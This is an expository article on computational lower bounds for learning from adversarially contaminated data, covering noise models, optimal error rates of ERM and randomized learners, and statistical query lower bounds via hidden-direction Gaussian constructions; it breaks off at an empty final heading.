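# Computational Lower Bounds for Robust Learning from Contaminated Training Data

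## What is contaminated training data, and when is learning from it called hard?

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning system learns a rule, and they are contaminated when an attacker has forged, altered or mislabeled some of them. Researchers in robust learning study how accurate a rule an algorithm can still learn from such data. For many problems, an algorithm with unlimited time can learn an accurate rule despite the attacker, while every known fast algorithm does worse or fails. Computational lower bounds are results that give evidence that no fast algorithm can do much better than the known ones.

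To build a spam filter by supervised learning, a developer might collect 10,000 messages, each labeled "spam" or "genuine", and turn each message into a list of d numbers, such as how often each of d words occurs in it. A learning algorithm receives the labeled lists and returns a function that labels new messages. If an attacker wrote 500 of the 10,000 messages, the contamination rate, η, is 0.05. The developer may know η, or an upper limit on it, but does not know which messages the attacker wrote.

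### The rule and the standard of success

Most of the lower bounds concern very simple functions. A halfspace multiplies each of the d numbers by a weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the total exceeds a threshold t and −1 otherwise, which can be written as the sign of w·x − t. In the filter, "lottery" might have a large positive weight and a colleague's name a negative one. Papers usually measure a halfspace's error as the share of wrong answers. A ReLU, the basic unit of many neural networks, computes a weighted sum z = w·x and outputs max(0, z). Since this output can be any nonnegative number, papers usually measure a ReLU's error as the average squared distance from the correct value.

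The usual standard of success comes from Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which the inputs are independent draws from a distribution D, and an unknown function c from a given class labels them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a function that disagrees with c on at most an ε share of fresh draws from D. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension of the class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For halfspaces in d dimensions, the VC dimension is d + 1. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

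The difficulty of learning also depends on what the learner knows about D. A distribution-free learner must succeed for every D, which is what a developer would want, since nobody can write down the distribution of email. A fixed-distribution learner needs to succeed only for one known D, typically the standard Gaussian. This assumption is unrealistic for email, but Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, call distributional assumptions unavoidable because there is strong evidence that distribution-free learning with noise is computationally hard even for halfspaces.

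### What the attacker sees and may change

Under adversarial label noise, the attacker can change only the labels. In the common version, the attacker acts before any sample is drawn. The inputs still come from D, but the attacker chooses the function that labels them, which may differ from the true function on at most an η fraction of inputs. Learning under this kind of noise is called agnostic learning. In the spam example, the attacker could mislabel about 500 messages but could not change the text of any message.

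Peter Huber's 1964 model lets the attacker write whole examples. The attacker picks any distribution E over labeled examples, again without seeing the sample, and the learner receives independent draws from the mixture (1 − η)·D + η·E. About 500 of the 10,000 messages then come from E and the rest from D.

In Valiant's 1985 malicious noise model, examples arrive one at a time. For each example, with probability η, the attacker may replace it with anything, having seen all the earlier examples but none of the later ones.

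Bounded contamination is the harshest of these models. The attacker sees the entire clean sample, then replaces any η fraction of the examples, both inputs and labels. Learning theorists call this nasty noise, although the original 2002 definition draws the number of replaced examples from a binomial distribution instead of capping it at ηn. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) treats this difference as inessential because its results hold for both versions.

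For example, suppose that 400 of the 10,000 clean messages are genuine invoices, and that the attacker wants the filter to block invoices. Under Huber contamination or malicious noise, clean messages are removed at random, so about 380 correctly labeled invoices remain. The attacker can outnumber them with 500 forged invoices labeled as spam but cannot remove them. Under bounded contamination, the attacker chooses which messages to delete, so it can replace all 400 genuine invoices with 500 forgeries.

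This also explains how the attackers rank in strength. A malicious attacker can imitate Huber's by drawing each replacement from E, and an attacker with bounded contamination can imitate a malicious one by flipping a coin to choose which examples to replace. An algorithm that withstands bounded contamination therefore withstands the other two, and if no fast algorithm withstands Huber's attacker, none withstands the stronger ones. Label noise is also a special case of bounded contamination. It is neither weaker nor stronger than Huber's model, because a label attacker cannot forge an invoice but can label every genuine one as spam.

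An attacker who sees the sample first can have a great advantage over one who must commit in advance. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example in which an algorithm counts the ones in a long string of fair coin flips and accepts if the count is a multiple of 100. An attacker who must commit in advance can barely affect the outcome, while one who sees the string can control it by changing a few flips. The remedy is to collect a larger sample and run the algorithm on a random part of it, which scrambles the attacker's adjustment. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that this remedy works for every type of corruption, with a polynomially larger sample. The bound grows with the fourth power of the original sample size, which for 10,000 messages is already 10^16.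 The theorem therefore settles which attackers differ for the purposes of complexity theory, but it is of little practical help to someone developing an actual filter. It also does not remove the difference in what an attacker may delete.

When some labels are deliberately wrong, no learner can guarantee near-zero error on the data it sees, so its error is compared with OPT, the error of the best function in the class on that data's distribution. If some halfspace labels all clean mail correctly and the attacker flips 5 percent of the labels, that halfspace errs only on the flipped ones, so OPT is at most 0.05. An agnostic learner must reach error at most OPT + ε, where ε now denotes the excess error that the developer tolerates. With OPT at 0.05 and ε at 0.01, the filter may disagree with up to 6 percent of the labels. For attackers who also change inputs, papers usually measure error on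 the clean distribution, where the best achievable error is on the order of η.

### Why running time is the obstacle

A learner with unlimited time can go through every function in the class and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training sample. This is called empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Blanc, Huang and colleagues point out that, for every PAC learnable class, ERM brings the error down to a constant multiple of the contamination rate η under both malicious noise and bounded contamination.

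With d = 1,000 words, halfspaces can split 10,000 messages in general position into two groups in more than 10^1,000 different ways, too many to check one by one. On clean data the learner can avoid this search, because finding a halfspace that makes no mistakes is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Once a few labels are wrong, such a halfspace may not exist, so the learner can no longer rely on this method. Finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

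In this field, an algorithm is efficient if its running time is at most a polynomial in d and 1/ε, such as d³/ε². With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is 10^11 steps, which an ordinary computer finishes in minutes. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues list a running time of roughly d^(1/ε²) for learning one halfspace under bounded contamination with Gaussian inputs. This is a polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but halving ε quadruples the exponent. With d = 1,000, the formula gives 10^12 steps at ε = 0.5, 10^48 at ε = 0.25 and 10^300 at ε = 0.1. (The formula omits constants and logarithms, so these figures show only how fast the running time grows.) Such a running time does not count as efficient, and lower bounds address whether a better one is possible.

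### The information-computation gap

An information-computation gap is a difference between what is possible with enough data and what an efficient algorithm can achieve. The gap can be in the error, the number of examples needed, or how strong a signal must be for an algorithm to detect it.

The standard illustration is a random network of n people, with no attacker involved. Each pair is acquainted with probability one half, except that a planted group of k people all know each other. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, reviews what is known about finding the group. Exhaustive search succeeds once k is slightly above 2·log₂ n, which is about 40 for a million people. The best known polynomial-time methods need k of the order of √n, or about a thousand. For group sizes in between, the data contain enough information to identify the group, but no known method can do so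 in polynomial time.

The same pattern appears with contaminated data, where weakening the attacker can make a problem statistically easy but leave it computationally hard. In *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) study regression, the prediction of a number, when the attacker can corrupt the responses but not the inputs. They construct an estimator that is more accurate than any estimator can be under Huber contamination, but they also give evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve this improvement. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) reports a gap between what is statistically and computationally achievable for a still weaker attacker, under which estimates converge to the truth even when most of the observed data are outliers.

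One way to argue that such a gap is real, and not just a sign that nobody has found the right algorithm yet, is to prove that a whole family of algorithms fails. The most important families here are statistical query algorithms, which receive only approximate averages over the data and never individual examples, and low-degree tests, which compute low-degree polynomials in the data. These bounds require no unproven assumptions, but how strongly they support a real gap depends on how much the family covers. The coverage is good for robust learning. In 2021, Blanc, Lange and colleagues knew of no algorithm with proven robustness to adversarial noise that fell outside the statistical query framework.

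Still, a problem can be easy even when every algorithm in a family fails on it. Low-degree tests cannot tell a random system of linear equations over the bits 0 and 1 from a system that has a solution, but Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of removing one variable at a time, does so quickly. For some years the reply was that Gaussian elimination fails when a few equations are wrong, and that low-degree tests might capture every algorithm that tolerates noise, at least on sufficiently symmetric problems. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) disproved a precise form of that conjecture, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) refuted the polynomial-time version. Buhai and colleagues designed their counterexample specifically to disprove the conjecture, using error-correcting codes. They still regard the failure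 of low-degree tests as evidence of hardness, but this evidence needs to be checked case by case.

The other approach is a reduction. It starts from a problem B, deciding whether an input contains hidden structure or is purely random, that people have long tried and failed to solve quickly. The proof gives a fast procedure for turning any such input into a training set. If the input has structure, some halfspace fits most of the labels, whereas if it is random, nothing predicts them better than a coin flip. Suppose a fast robust learner existed. We could run it on the training set and test its output on fresh examples, where the error would be clearly below one half if the input had structure and near one half otherwise. This would solve B quickly, so if B is hard, no such learner exists.

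A reduction applies to every algorithm, including those not yet invented, but its conclusion is only as credible as the belief that B is hard. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, attribute such beliefs to long records of failed attempts and to links with worst-case complexity. Reductions are also difficult to build, because the translated data must follow the exact distribution that the learning problem specifies.

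Neither approach proves that every fast algorithm fails. Wein explains that such a proof is out of reach at present because it would settle whether P equals NP, the central open question about efficient computation. Even assuming that P and NP differ would not be enough. NP-hardness concerns the worst possible input, while a learner has to handle only typical samples from a distribution, and no known technique carries hardness from the first setting to the second for problems of this kind. Careful authors therefore claim only evidence of hardness. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026), for example, presents its low-degree bounds as "conjectural evidence" about polynomial-time algorithms in general. When a paper on robust learning calls a problem hard, it likewise means that there is evidence, but no proof, that every fast algorithm fails.

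### Backdoors and the defender's position

So far the attacker has only wanted to make the filter less accurate. A subtler aim is to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger, some feature that the attacker knows and others would not think to try. The spam attacker could put an odd phrase into all 500 messages, write them as advertisements and label them genuine. The finished filter might then work perfectly on ordinary mail but let through any advertisement that contains the phrase. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) models this as a game in which the attacker alters a function at the trigger and almost nowhere else, and the defender tries to recognize the trigger when it arrives. A company that buys the finished filter has no training messages to examine, but it can search the model's parameters for signs of tampering,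 which is called weight inspection. The developer has all 10,000 messages, including the 500 poisoned ones. The lower bounds lead to the question of whether this makes the developer's task any easier than the buyer's, or whether finding the poison can be computationally infeasible for both.

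## How accurate could a learner with unlimited computing time be?

Measuring how much accuracy fast algorithms give up requires knowing the lowest error any algorithm could reach, where error means disagreement with the true function on clean inputs. That lowest error is on the order of η, but the exact multiple depends on what the attacker may do, whether the learner knows the input distribution, and whether the final classifier may make randomized predictions.

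### Why ERM errs on at most 2η

Suppose the attacker replaces 500 of the developer's 10,000 messages, so η is 0.05. Suppose also that some function c in the class labels all clean mail correctly. Then c can be wrong only on the 500 forgeries in the altered sample. ERM returns the function h in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on this sample, so h also makes at most 500 mistakes.

Those mistakes can fall anywhere in the sample. In the worst case, h agrees with every forged label and makes all 500 mistakes on clean messages that are still in the sample. It may also misclassify all 500 clean messages that the attacker deleted, because the sample no longer contains them. Altogether, h misclassifies at most 1,000 of the original 10,000 messages, a fraction of 2η.

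The last step is to extend the bound from the original messages to new mail. If the number of clean examples is on the order of the VC dimension divided by ε², then with high probability every function in the class has an error on those examples within ε of its error on fresh data. This holds for all the functions at once, so it covers h even though the attacker influenced which function ERM returned. The error of h on new clean mail is therefore at most 2η + ε.

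Malicious noise is milder than bounded contamination because the attacker cannot choose which examples to delete. The remaining clean examples are still a random sample from D, so the error bound needs no extra term for the deleted ones. ERM makes at most ηn mistakes on about (1 − η)n clean examples, so its error is at most η/(1 − η) + ε. Ignoring ε, the bound for η = 0.05 is about 0.053, compared with 0.10 under bounded contamination.

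### An attack that forces the error up to 2η

Now let η be 0.1, and suppose that identical copies of one newsletter make up 20 percent of the mail. The class contains two functions that agree on everything except the newsletter, which one labels genuine and the other labels spam. About 2,000 of the 10,000 messages are copies of the newsletter. The attacker chooses the label for each copy by tossing a fair coin. About half of the labels stay correct, so the attacker alters about 1,000 of them, which is the whole budget.

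The learner sees a newsletter with evenly split labels, whichever function is the true one. Since the data have the same distribution in both cases, neither a larger sample nor more computing time helps. A deterministic classifier has to give the newsletter a single label, and if that label is wrong, its error is 0.2, or 2η. A classifier that tosses a fair coin for each copy has error 0.1 in both cases. More generally, answering "spam" with probability p gives error 0.2p if the newsletter is genuine and 0.2(1 − p) if it is spam, so p = 1/2 minimizes the worst-case error.

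In *PAC learning with nasty noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) introduced bounded contamination and proved the 2η limit for every non-trivial class of functions. They also proved that a polynomial number of examples is enough to get arbitrarily close to 2η whenever the VC dimension is finite, but warned that their algorithm might not be efficient. The newsletter attack fits their definition of the attacker exactly, because each message is a copy with probability 0.2 and then gets a false label with probability 1/2, so the number of altered messages follows a binomial distribution with rate 0.1.

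The limit for malicious noise dates from 1993, when Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that a learner can guarantee error ε only if the contamination rate η is below ε/(1 + ε). Equivalently, the error cannot go below η/(1 − η). To be right 90 percent of the time, a learner needs a contamination rate below about 9 percent. The newsletter example shows why, except that a malicious attacker cannot pick out existing copies to relabel and has to add false ones instead. If the newsletter makes up one ninth of clean mail and η is 0.1, then clean copies account for 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 of the sample, and the attacker can add an equal number of falsely labeled copies. A deterministic classifier may then be wrong on one ninth of the mail, which is η/(1 − η).

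Kearns and Li's construction has four inputs but uses the same idea of two true functions that produce identical data. They remark that all their results also hold for classifiers that toss coins. This result does not seem to, since tossing a coin on the disputed inputs halves the error in both cases.

### How much randomness gains

Blanc (2026) objects in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that, in the 2η argument, the attacker can produce random labels but the learner cannot give random answers. The argument also depends on an input that appears repeatedly. If every input is rare, the learner can pick a random answer once for each input and keep it. The mistakes average out over many inputs, so the resulting deterministic classifier is about as good as the randomized one. Gaussian inputs never repeat, so 2η is not a barrier for them. For example, if two halfspaces through the origin disagree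 on a 2η share of Gaussian inputs, the halfspace midway between them disagrees with each on only an η share.

Randomness makes a difference for distributions with heavily repeated inputs. Blanc determined the best possible error of randomized classifiers in each model, up to an arbitrarily small ε. The numbers below are for η = 0.1.

| Attacker | Best deterministic error | Best randomized error |
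|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) = 0.111 | half of η/(1 − η) = 0.056 |
| Bounded contamination, distribution-free | 2η = 0.2 | 3η/2 = 0.15 |
| Bounded contamination, fixed distribution | 2η = 0.2 | η = 0.1 |
| Adversarial label noise | 2η = 0.2 | η = 0.1 |

The entries for label noise assume that error is measured against the true function. If error is instead measured as disagreement with the labels the learner sees, as is usual in agnostic learning, ERM is already optimal, with error of about η, and randomization doesn't reduce it.

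The factor of one half is easiest to explain when only two functions are plausible. Under malicious noise, suppose that each contradicts an η share of the sample and that they contradict different examples. If the first function is true, the examples it contradicts are forged and the ones the second contradicts are clean. A learner that picks the second function is then wrong on a clean η share of the sample, while one that tosses a coin wherever the two disagree is wrong on only half as much. When many functions are plausible, the learner cannot toss a coin at every disagreement, because on almost every input, some pair of them may disagree. Blanc's classifier instead draws functions at random from a carefully weighted mixture and usually takes a majority vote of seven. Blanc also shows that picking one function from the class at random cannot always reach the optimal error, so the learner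 needs some step outside the class, such as this vote.

According to Blanc, work from 1999 showed that no learner can get its error below half of η/(1 − η), but with samples of reasonable size, that work got the error down only to six sevenths of η/(1 − η).

The same classifier has error 3η/2 under bounded contamination. Its mistakes on the remaining clean messages amount to η/2 of the whole sample, where plain ERM might make η, and the deleted messages can add another η. Blanc and colleagues earlier showed how to convert a distribution-free learner with error τ under malicious noise into one with error of about τ(1 − η) + η under bounded contamination, which also gives 3η/2.

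Better coin tossing cannot bring this down to η for a distribution-free learner. Suppose η is again 0.1, a newsletter and a bank statement each make up about 10 percent of the mail, and some 1,000 other standard messages make up 0.08 percent each. Any combination of labels is possible. The attacker deletes almost all the bank statements, mislabels the rest, which make up 0.08 percent of the sample, and replaces the deleted ones with falsely labeled newsletters. The sample now contains a newsletter with evenly split labels and about 1,000 rare messages with consistent labels. One of these seemingly rare messages is the bank statement, which is actually common and has a false label, but nothing in the sample indicates which one it is. The learner can do no better than to accept all the consistent labels, which adds 0.1 to its error because of the bank statement, and to toss a coin on the newsletter,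 which adds 0.05.

A learner that knows the distribution would notice that a message expected to make up 10 percent of the sample has nearly vanished. It could then distrust the bank statement's label and toss a coin there too, for a total error of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

### Certifying how much the attacker must have changed

For the fixed-distribution case, Blanc turns this kind of reasoning into a general method. The learner does not know the true function, so it considers every function c in the class and asks what share of the examples the attacker would have had to replace if c were the true function. A lower bound on that share is a corruption certificate for c. The learner then looks for a single randomized classifier h whose error against each c is at most the certificate for c, plus ε. The attacker replaced at most about η of the examples, so the true function's certificate is at most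 about η, and h's error against the true function is also at most about η.

One sign of tampering is that labels in the sample S disagree with c. Another is that some set F of inputs occurs more often in S than it should under D. The certificate combines them by taking the largest value, over a suitable family of sets F, of

Pr_S[c(x) ≠ y or x is in F] − Pr_D[x is in F].

If c is the true function, no label in the original sample disagrees with it, so the event in the first term occurs there about as often as x falls in F under D. Each replacement can raise the count by at most one. The difference therefore cannot exceed the share of replaced examples by more than a sampling error, which is small as long as the sets F are simple enough. (Blanc also allows F to include an input with some probability.)

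In the bank statement example, the true function disagrees with about 10 percent of the labels. A rival function that accepts the false label on the bank statement disagrees with half of the newsletters, so its certificate is also about 0.1. The other two functions that can be made by changing the labels of these two messages also have certificates of about 0.1. A classifier that has to stay within 0.1 of all four functions must label both messages by a fair coin toss.

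Blanc uses von Neumann's minimax theorem to prove that one classifier can meet all these demands, even when the class is large. The proof treats the problem as a game in which an opponent chooses a probability distribution over the functions in the class and the learner replies with a classifier. The weighted majority vote of the opponent's functions is a good enough reply because its average error is at most the average certificate. Since the learner has a good reply to every distribution, the minimax theorem guarantees a single randomized classifier that meets the demand for every function.

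The theorem guarantees that this classifier exists but gives no fast way to find it. Blanc's algorithm for this case searches through mixtures of majority votes by brute force. Blanc left open whether a fast method for ERM would make this search unnecessary.

### What a fast method for ERM would make possible

In September 2026, Klivans and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches error η + ε under bounded contamination, assuming access to an ERM oracle. This oracle is a hypothetical subroutine that carries out ERM on any labeled dataset in a single step. The algorithm uses a second sample of unlabeled inputs that the attacker has not touched, in place of a full description of D. The size of this sample grows roughly as the VC dimension divided by ε⁴, so a spam filter developer would need a lot of untouched mail.

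The algorithm plays the minimax game over many rounds. In each round, the opponent holds a weighted mixture of functions, and the learner replies with a majority vote. The score of a function c is the vote's error against c minus a certificate for c. Blanc's result about majority votes guarantees that the average score over the current mixture stays below about ε. The opponent then shifts some weight toward a function that has scored highly so far, while a penalty keeps the mixture from changing too abruptly.

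The algorithm can find that function with one call to the oracle. The score depends linearly on c's outputs on the two samples, so it effectively assigns each input a preferred label and a weight. The best function has the greatest weighted agreement with these labels. Finding it is ERM on a dataset that the algorithm constructs by drawing inputs with larger weights more often.

The procedure, an online version of the Frank–Wolfe method from convex optimization, has a no-regret guarantee. Over T rounds, no fixed function's total score exceeds the mixtures' total by more than about T^(3/4). This includes the true function, even though the algorithm never identifies it. Averaged over the rounds, the error of the majority votes against the true function is therefore at most its certificate plus ε plus a term of order T^(−1/4). The final classifier picks a round at random and uses that round's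 vote. To push the last term below ε, T has to be of order 1/ε⁴. The algorithm as written runs for (300/ε)⁴ rounds, or about 8 × 10^13 oracle calls at ε = 0.1. Blanc's learner with error 3η/2 needs only on the order of 1/ε calls and no untouched sample, so removing the last η/2 of error would take far more resources in practice.

Everything apart from the oracle calls runs in polynomial time, so a fast method for ERM would yield a fast learner with the best possible error for these problems. This does not help with halfspaces, where ERM is NP-hard in the worst case. A proof that no fast learner can reach η + ε would also prove that ERM has no fast algorithm. The converse does not follow, because a learner might reach the same error without solving ERM. Klivans and colleagues give algorithms that do so for some classes and input distributions.

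## How can one prove that every statistical query algorithm fails?

Some of the evidence that fast algorithms do not reach these error limits comes from lower bounds for statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which access the data only through approximate averages. Michael Kearns introduced the SQ model in the 1990s as a way to design noise-tolerant algorithms.

### Queries, tolerance and sample size

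A statistical query is a function f that turns a single example into a number between −1 and 1. The algorithm submits f to an oracle, which returns a number within a tolerance τ of the average of f over the distribution. In the spam filter, f could equal 1 for messages that contain "lottery" and carry the label "spam", and 0 for all others. If such messages make up 3 percent of the mail and τ is 0.01, the oracle may return anything from 0.02 to 0.04. The algorithm can choose each query based on earlier answers. Lower bounds are proved for an oracle that always gives the least helpful answer within the tolerance. When an attacker has contaminated the data, the averages are over the contaminated distribution, since the learner has no access to any other.

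A real learner has no oracle, but it can average f over a sample. With n independent examples, the error of this average is typically no more than about 1/√n, so a tolerance of τ corresponds to about 1/τ² examples. The developer's 10,000 messages therefore support a tolerance of about 0.01. (Averages of rare events are more accurate than that. A refined oracle, VSTAT(n), allows only the error that n examples would typically give for the query in question. The two oracles are polynomially equivalent.)

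Many standard methods need only such averages. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) lists spectral methods, moment and tensor methods, and expectation maximization (EM). A spectral method might estimate the covariance matrix, whose entries are averages of products of two coordinates. With d = 1,000 that takes about 500,000 queries, after which the algorithm can compute eigenvectors without looking at the data again. EM alternates between guessing which group each example belongs to and re-estimating the groups from weighted averages. Least-squares polynomial regression also needs only averages, because its coefficients solve a system of linear equations whose entries are averages of products of monomials. In each case the algorithm has to rescale or cut off the functions it averages to keep them bounded.

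An SQ lower bound does not rigorously imply that gradient descent and certain convex programs fail, though researchers often say that it rules them out. Wein explains that this claim holds only in the weaker sense that the standard analysis of these methods works within the SQ model.

The model counts only an algorithm's queries. It places no limit on the computation between them, and f may even be a function that no computer could evaluate in a reasonable time. The lower bounds therefore rest entirely on the algorithm's limited access to the data. The answers are only approximate, and f takes one example at a time, so the algorithm can never compare two examples directly.

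### Hiding a direction in Gaussian data

The usual way to prove that every SQ algorithm fails is to construct data that differ from a standard Gaussian only along one unknown direction. Let A be a distribution on the real line and v a unit vector in d dimensions. Under the distribution P_v, the component of x along v follows A, and the components perpendicular to v are independent standard Gaussians. In the hidden-direction problem, an algorithm must distinguish P_v, for an unknown random v, from a standard Gaussian in all d dimensions.

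An attacker can create this situation by contaminating Gaussian data. Suppose that the clean data have variance 1 in every direction except v, where the variance is 15/19, or about 0.79. With η = 0.05, the attacker adds points whose component along v is Gaussian with variance 1, centered at +2 for half of them and at −2 for the rest. The combined distribution along v is

A = 0.95·N(0, 0.79) + 0.025·N(2, 1) + 0.025·N(−2, 1).

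The mean and third moment of A are zero by symmetry. Its variance is 0.95 × 15/19 + 0.05 × (1 + 4) = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The first three moments of A therefore match those of N(0, 1), but the fourth is about 3.93 instead of 3. The forged points do not stand out individually, because they lie only about 2 units from the center along v, while any data point, clean or forged, has length about 32 when d = 1,000.

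Matching moments is necessary for hardness. If A had the wrong variance, the covariance matrix would reveal v. More generally, if A and N(0, 1) differ substantially in one of their first m moments, an algorithm can detect the difference with roughly d^m queries by estimating all the m-th order moments of the data. Guessing directions at random doesn't help, because the data look almost Gaussian along nearly every direction. In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that matching the first m moments is also essentially sufficient for hardness, provided that a measure of the distance between A and N(0, 1) is finite.

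### Why two hidden directions look unrelated

The proof starts by comparing P_u and P_v for two different directions. Let G be the density of N(0, 1), and let r(z) = A(z)/G(z). Since P_v differs from the standard Gaussian only along v, the ratio of their densities at a point x is r(v·x). The correlation of P_u and P_v is

χ(u, v) = E[(r(u·x) − 1)·(r(v·x) − 1)],

where the average is over standard Gaussian x. If u = v, this becomes χ²(A) = E[(r(z) − 1)²] for standard normal z, the chi-squared size of A, which measures how far A is from N(0, 1). For the contaminated example it is about 0.054.

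The next step is to expand r in Hermite polynomials, which begin h₀ = 1, h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2 and h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6. Under N(0, 1), the average of h_j·h_k is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. When χ²(A) is finite, r(z) is a sum of terms a_k·h_k(z), where a_k is the average of h_k under A. The polynomial h_k has degree k. If A matches the first m moments of N(0, 1), then for k from 1 to m the average of h_k is the same under A as under N(0, 1), which is zero. Only later terms remain:

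r(z) − 1 = a_(m+1)·h_(m+1)(z) + a_(m+2)·h_(m+2)(z) + …

The sum of the squares of these coefficients is exactly χ²(A).

Now let ρ = u·v. For Gaussian x, one can write v·x as ρ·(u·x) + √(1 − ρ²)·g, where g is fresh standard Gaussian noise. Averaging h_k(v·x) over g leaves ρ^k·h_k(u·x). For k = 2, for example, the average of (v·x)² − 1 is ρ²(u·x)² + (1 − ρ²) − 1, which equals ρ²·((u·x)² − 1). The higher the degree of a term, the more the noise shrinks it. Multiplying the two expansions and averaging gives

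χ(u, v) = a_(m+1)²·ρ^(m+1) + a_(m+2)²·ρ^(m+2) + …

Since |ρ| is at most 1, it follows that

|χ(u, v)| ≤ |u·v|^(m+1)·χ²(A).

Each additional matched moment thus multiplies the bound by another factor of |u·v|, which is small for most pairs of directions in high dimensions.

### From small correlations to many queries

Suppose that the oracle answers every query f with the average of f under the standard Gaussian, whatever the true distribution is. This answer is permitted under P_v if the average of f under P_v is within τ of the Gaussian average. Otherwise, the query eliminates v. The proof therefore needs to bound how many directions one query can eliminate.

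Take N directions such that the correlation of any two is at most γ in absolute value, and write β for χ²(A). Let f eliminate k of them, v₁ to v_k. Each of the k differences exceeds τ in absolute value, so their absolute values add up to more than kτ. This total is also the Gaussian average of f times a sum of the functions r(v_i·x) − 1, each with a plus or minus sign. Because f lies between −1 and 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the total by the square root of the average of that sum squared. Multiplying out the square gives k terms of size β and k(k − 1) terms of size at most γ. Therefore k²τ² < kβ + k(k − 1)γ, and for τ² > γ,

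k < (β − γ)/(τ² − γ).

With τ² = 2γ, each query eliminates fewer than β/γ directions, so eliminating all N takes at least N·γ/β queries. Until then, some direction v is consistent with every answer, and the algorithm cannot tell P_v from a Gaussian.

The SQ dimension of the problem for the given γ and β is essentially the largest possible N. When the algorithm has to find the distribution and not just detect it, the definition also guards against lucky guesses by requiring that, for any answer the algorithm might give, N distributions remain after removing those for which the answer is correct.

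High-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. For any constant c between 0 and 1/2, there are at least 2^(Ω(d^c)) unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most of order d^(c − 1/2), where Ω hides a constant factor. Random vectors have this property with positive probability. Putting this into the correlation bound makes γ of order d^(−(m+1)(1/2 − c))·χ²(A). The conclusion is that, for d large enough compared with m, an SQ algorithm needs one of two things:

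- at least 2^(Ω(d^(c/2))) queries, or
- a query with tolerance below the order of d^(−(m+1)(1/4 − c/2))·√χ²(A).

When c is close to zero and χ²(A) is moderate, the required tolerance is about d^(−(m+1)/4), which corresponds to about d^((m+1)/2) examples. For m = 3, the tolerance is about 1/d, which corresponds to about d² examples.

### Rough numbers for d = 1,000

In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have an inner product of about 1/√1,000, or 0.032, and the fourth power of that is one millionth. For the contaminated example, where χ²(A) is 0.054, the correlation is about 5 × 10^−8. A query would need a tolerance of around 0.0002 to detect anything, which takes roughly 20 million examples. With unlimited time, a number of examples proportional to d is enough, but the known methods that use so few search an exponentially large list of candidate directions.

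These figures show how the bound scales, but they overstate what the proof guarantees for d = 1,000, because a large collection of directions includes some pairs that are closer than typical. Among 20,000 random directions, all inner products are very probably below 0.2. The bound on the correlations is then 0.2⁴ × 0.054, or about 0.00009. With this bound, the formula guarantees only that an algorithm with a tolerance of 0.013, which around 6,000 examples provide, needs about 32 queries. The theorem becomes powerful as d grows, because the number of available directions increases faster than any polynomial in d.

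Even then, the bound for m = 3 does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that uses d² examples. Ruling out every polynomial-time SQ algorithm requires constructing distributions A for which m grows as the target accuracy becomes stricter, as Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart did for means and covariances. They stress that these are bounds on running time, because exponential-time SQ algorithms can solve the same problems with close to the minimum number of examples.

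### Removing the chi-squared condition

The derivation breaks down if χ²(A) is infinite, which happens whenever A puts positive probability on a single point. A finite but very large value can be just as damaging. In list-decodable mean estimation, where outliers outnumber the clean data and the algorithm may return a short list of candidate means, χ²(A) grows exponentially in a power of 1/α, where α is the fraction of data that is clean. For small α, the tolerance in the theorem exceeds 1, which makes the theorem vacuous because every query takes values between −1 and 1.

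Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024) proved in *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* that moment matching alone is enough for an SQ lower bound. If A matches the first m moments of N(0, 1), with m even and small compared with d, an SQ algorithm needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d or a tolerance of about d^(−m/4). If the moments match only approximately, the bound still holds, but its tolerance rises by about the size of the mismatch.

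This proof expands the query f in Hermite polynomials instead of expanding A. It shows that any fixed f has nearly the same average under P_v as under the Gaussian, for all but an exponentially small fraction of directions v. The higher moments of A could be infinite, so the proof first cuts off the tails of A and shows that this changes little.

The exponent m/4 is nearly the best possible for a theorem this general, because there is an A for which a single query of tolerance d^(−(m+2)/4) solves the problem. Dropping the condition can weaken the bound, however. The contaminated example matches three moments, but the new theorem requires an even number, so it can use only two and gives a tolerance of about 1/√d, whereas the 2017 theorem gives nearly 1/d. The new theorem is useful mainly when χ²(A) is huge or infinite. This includes discrete A, for which methods outside the SQ model can succeed.

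### The link with low-degree tests

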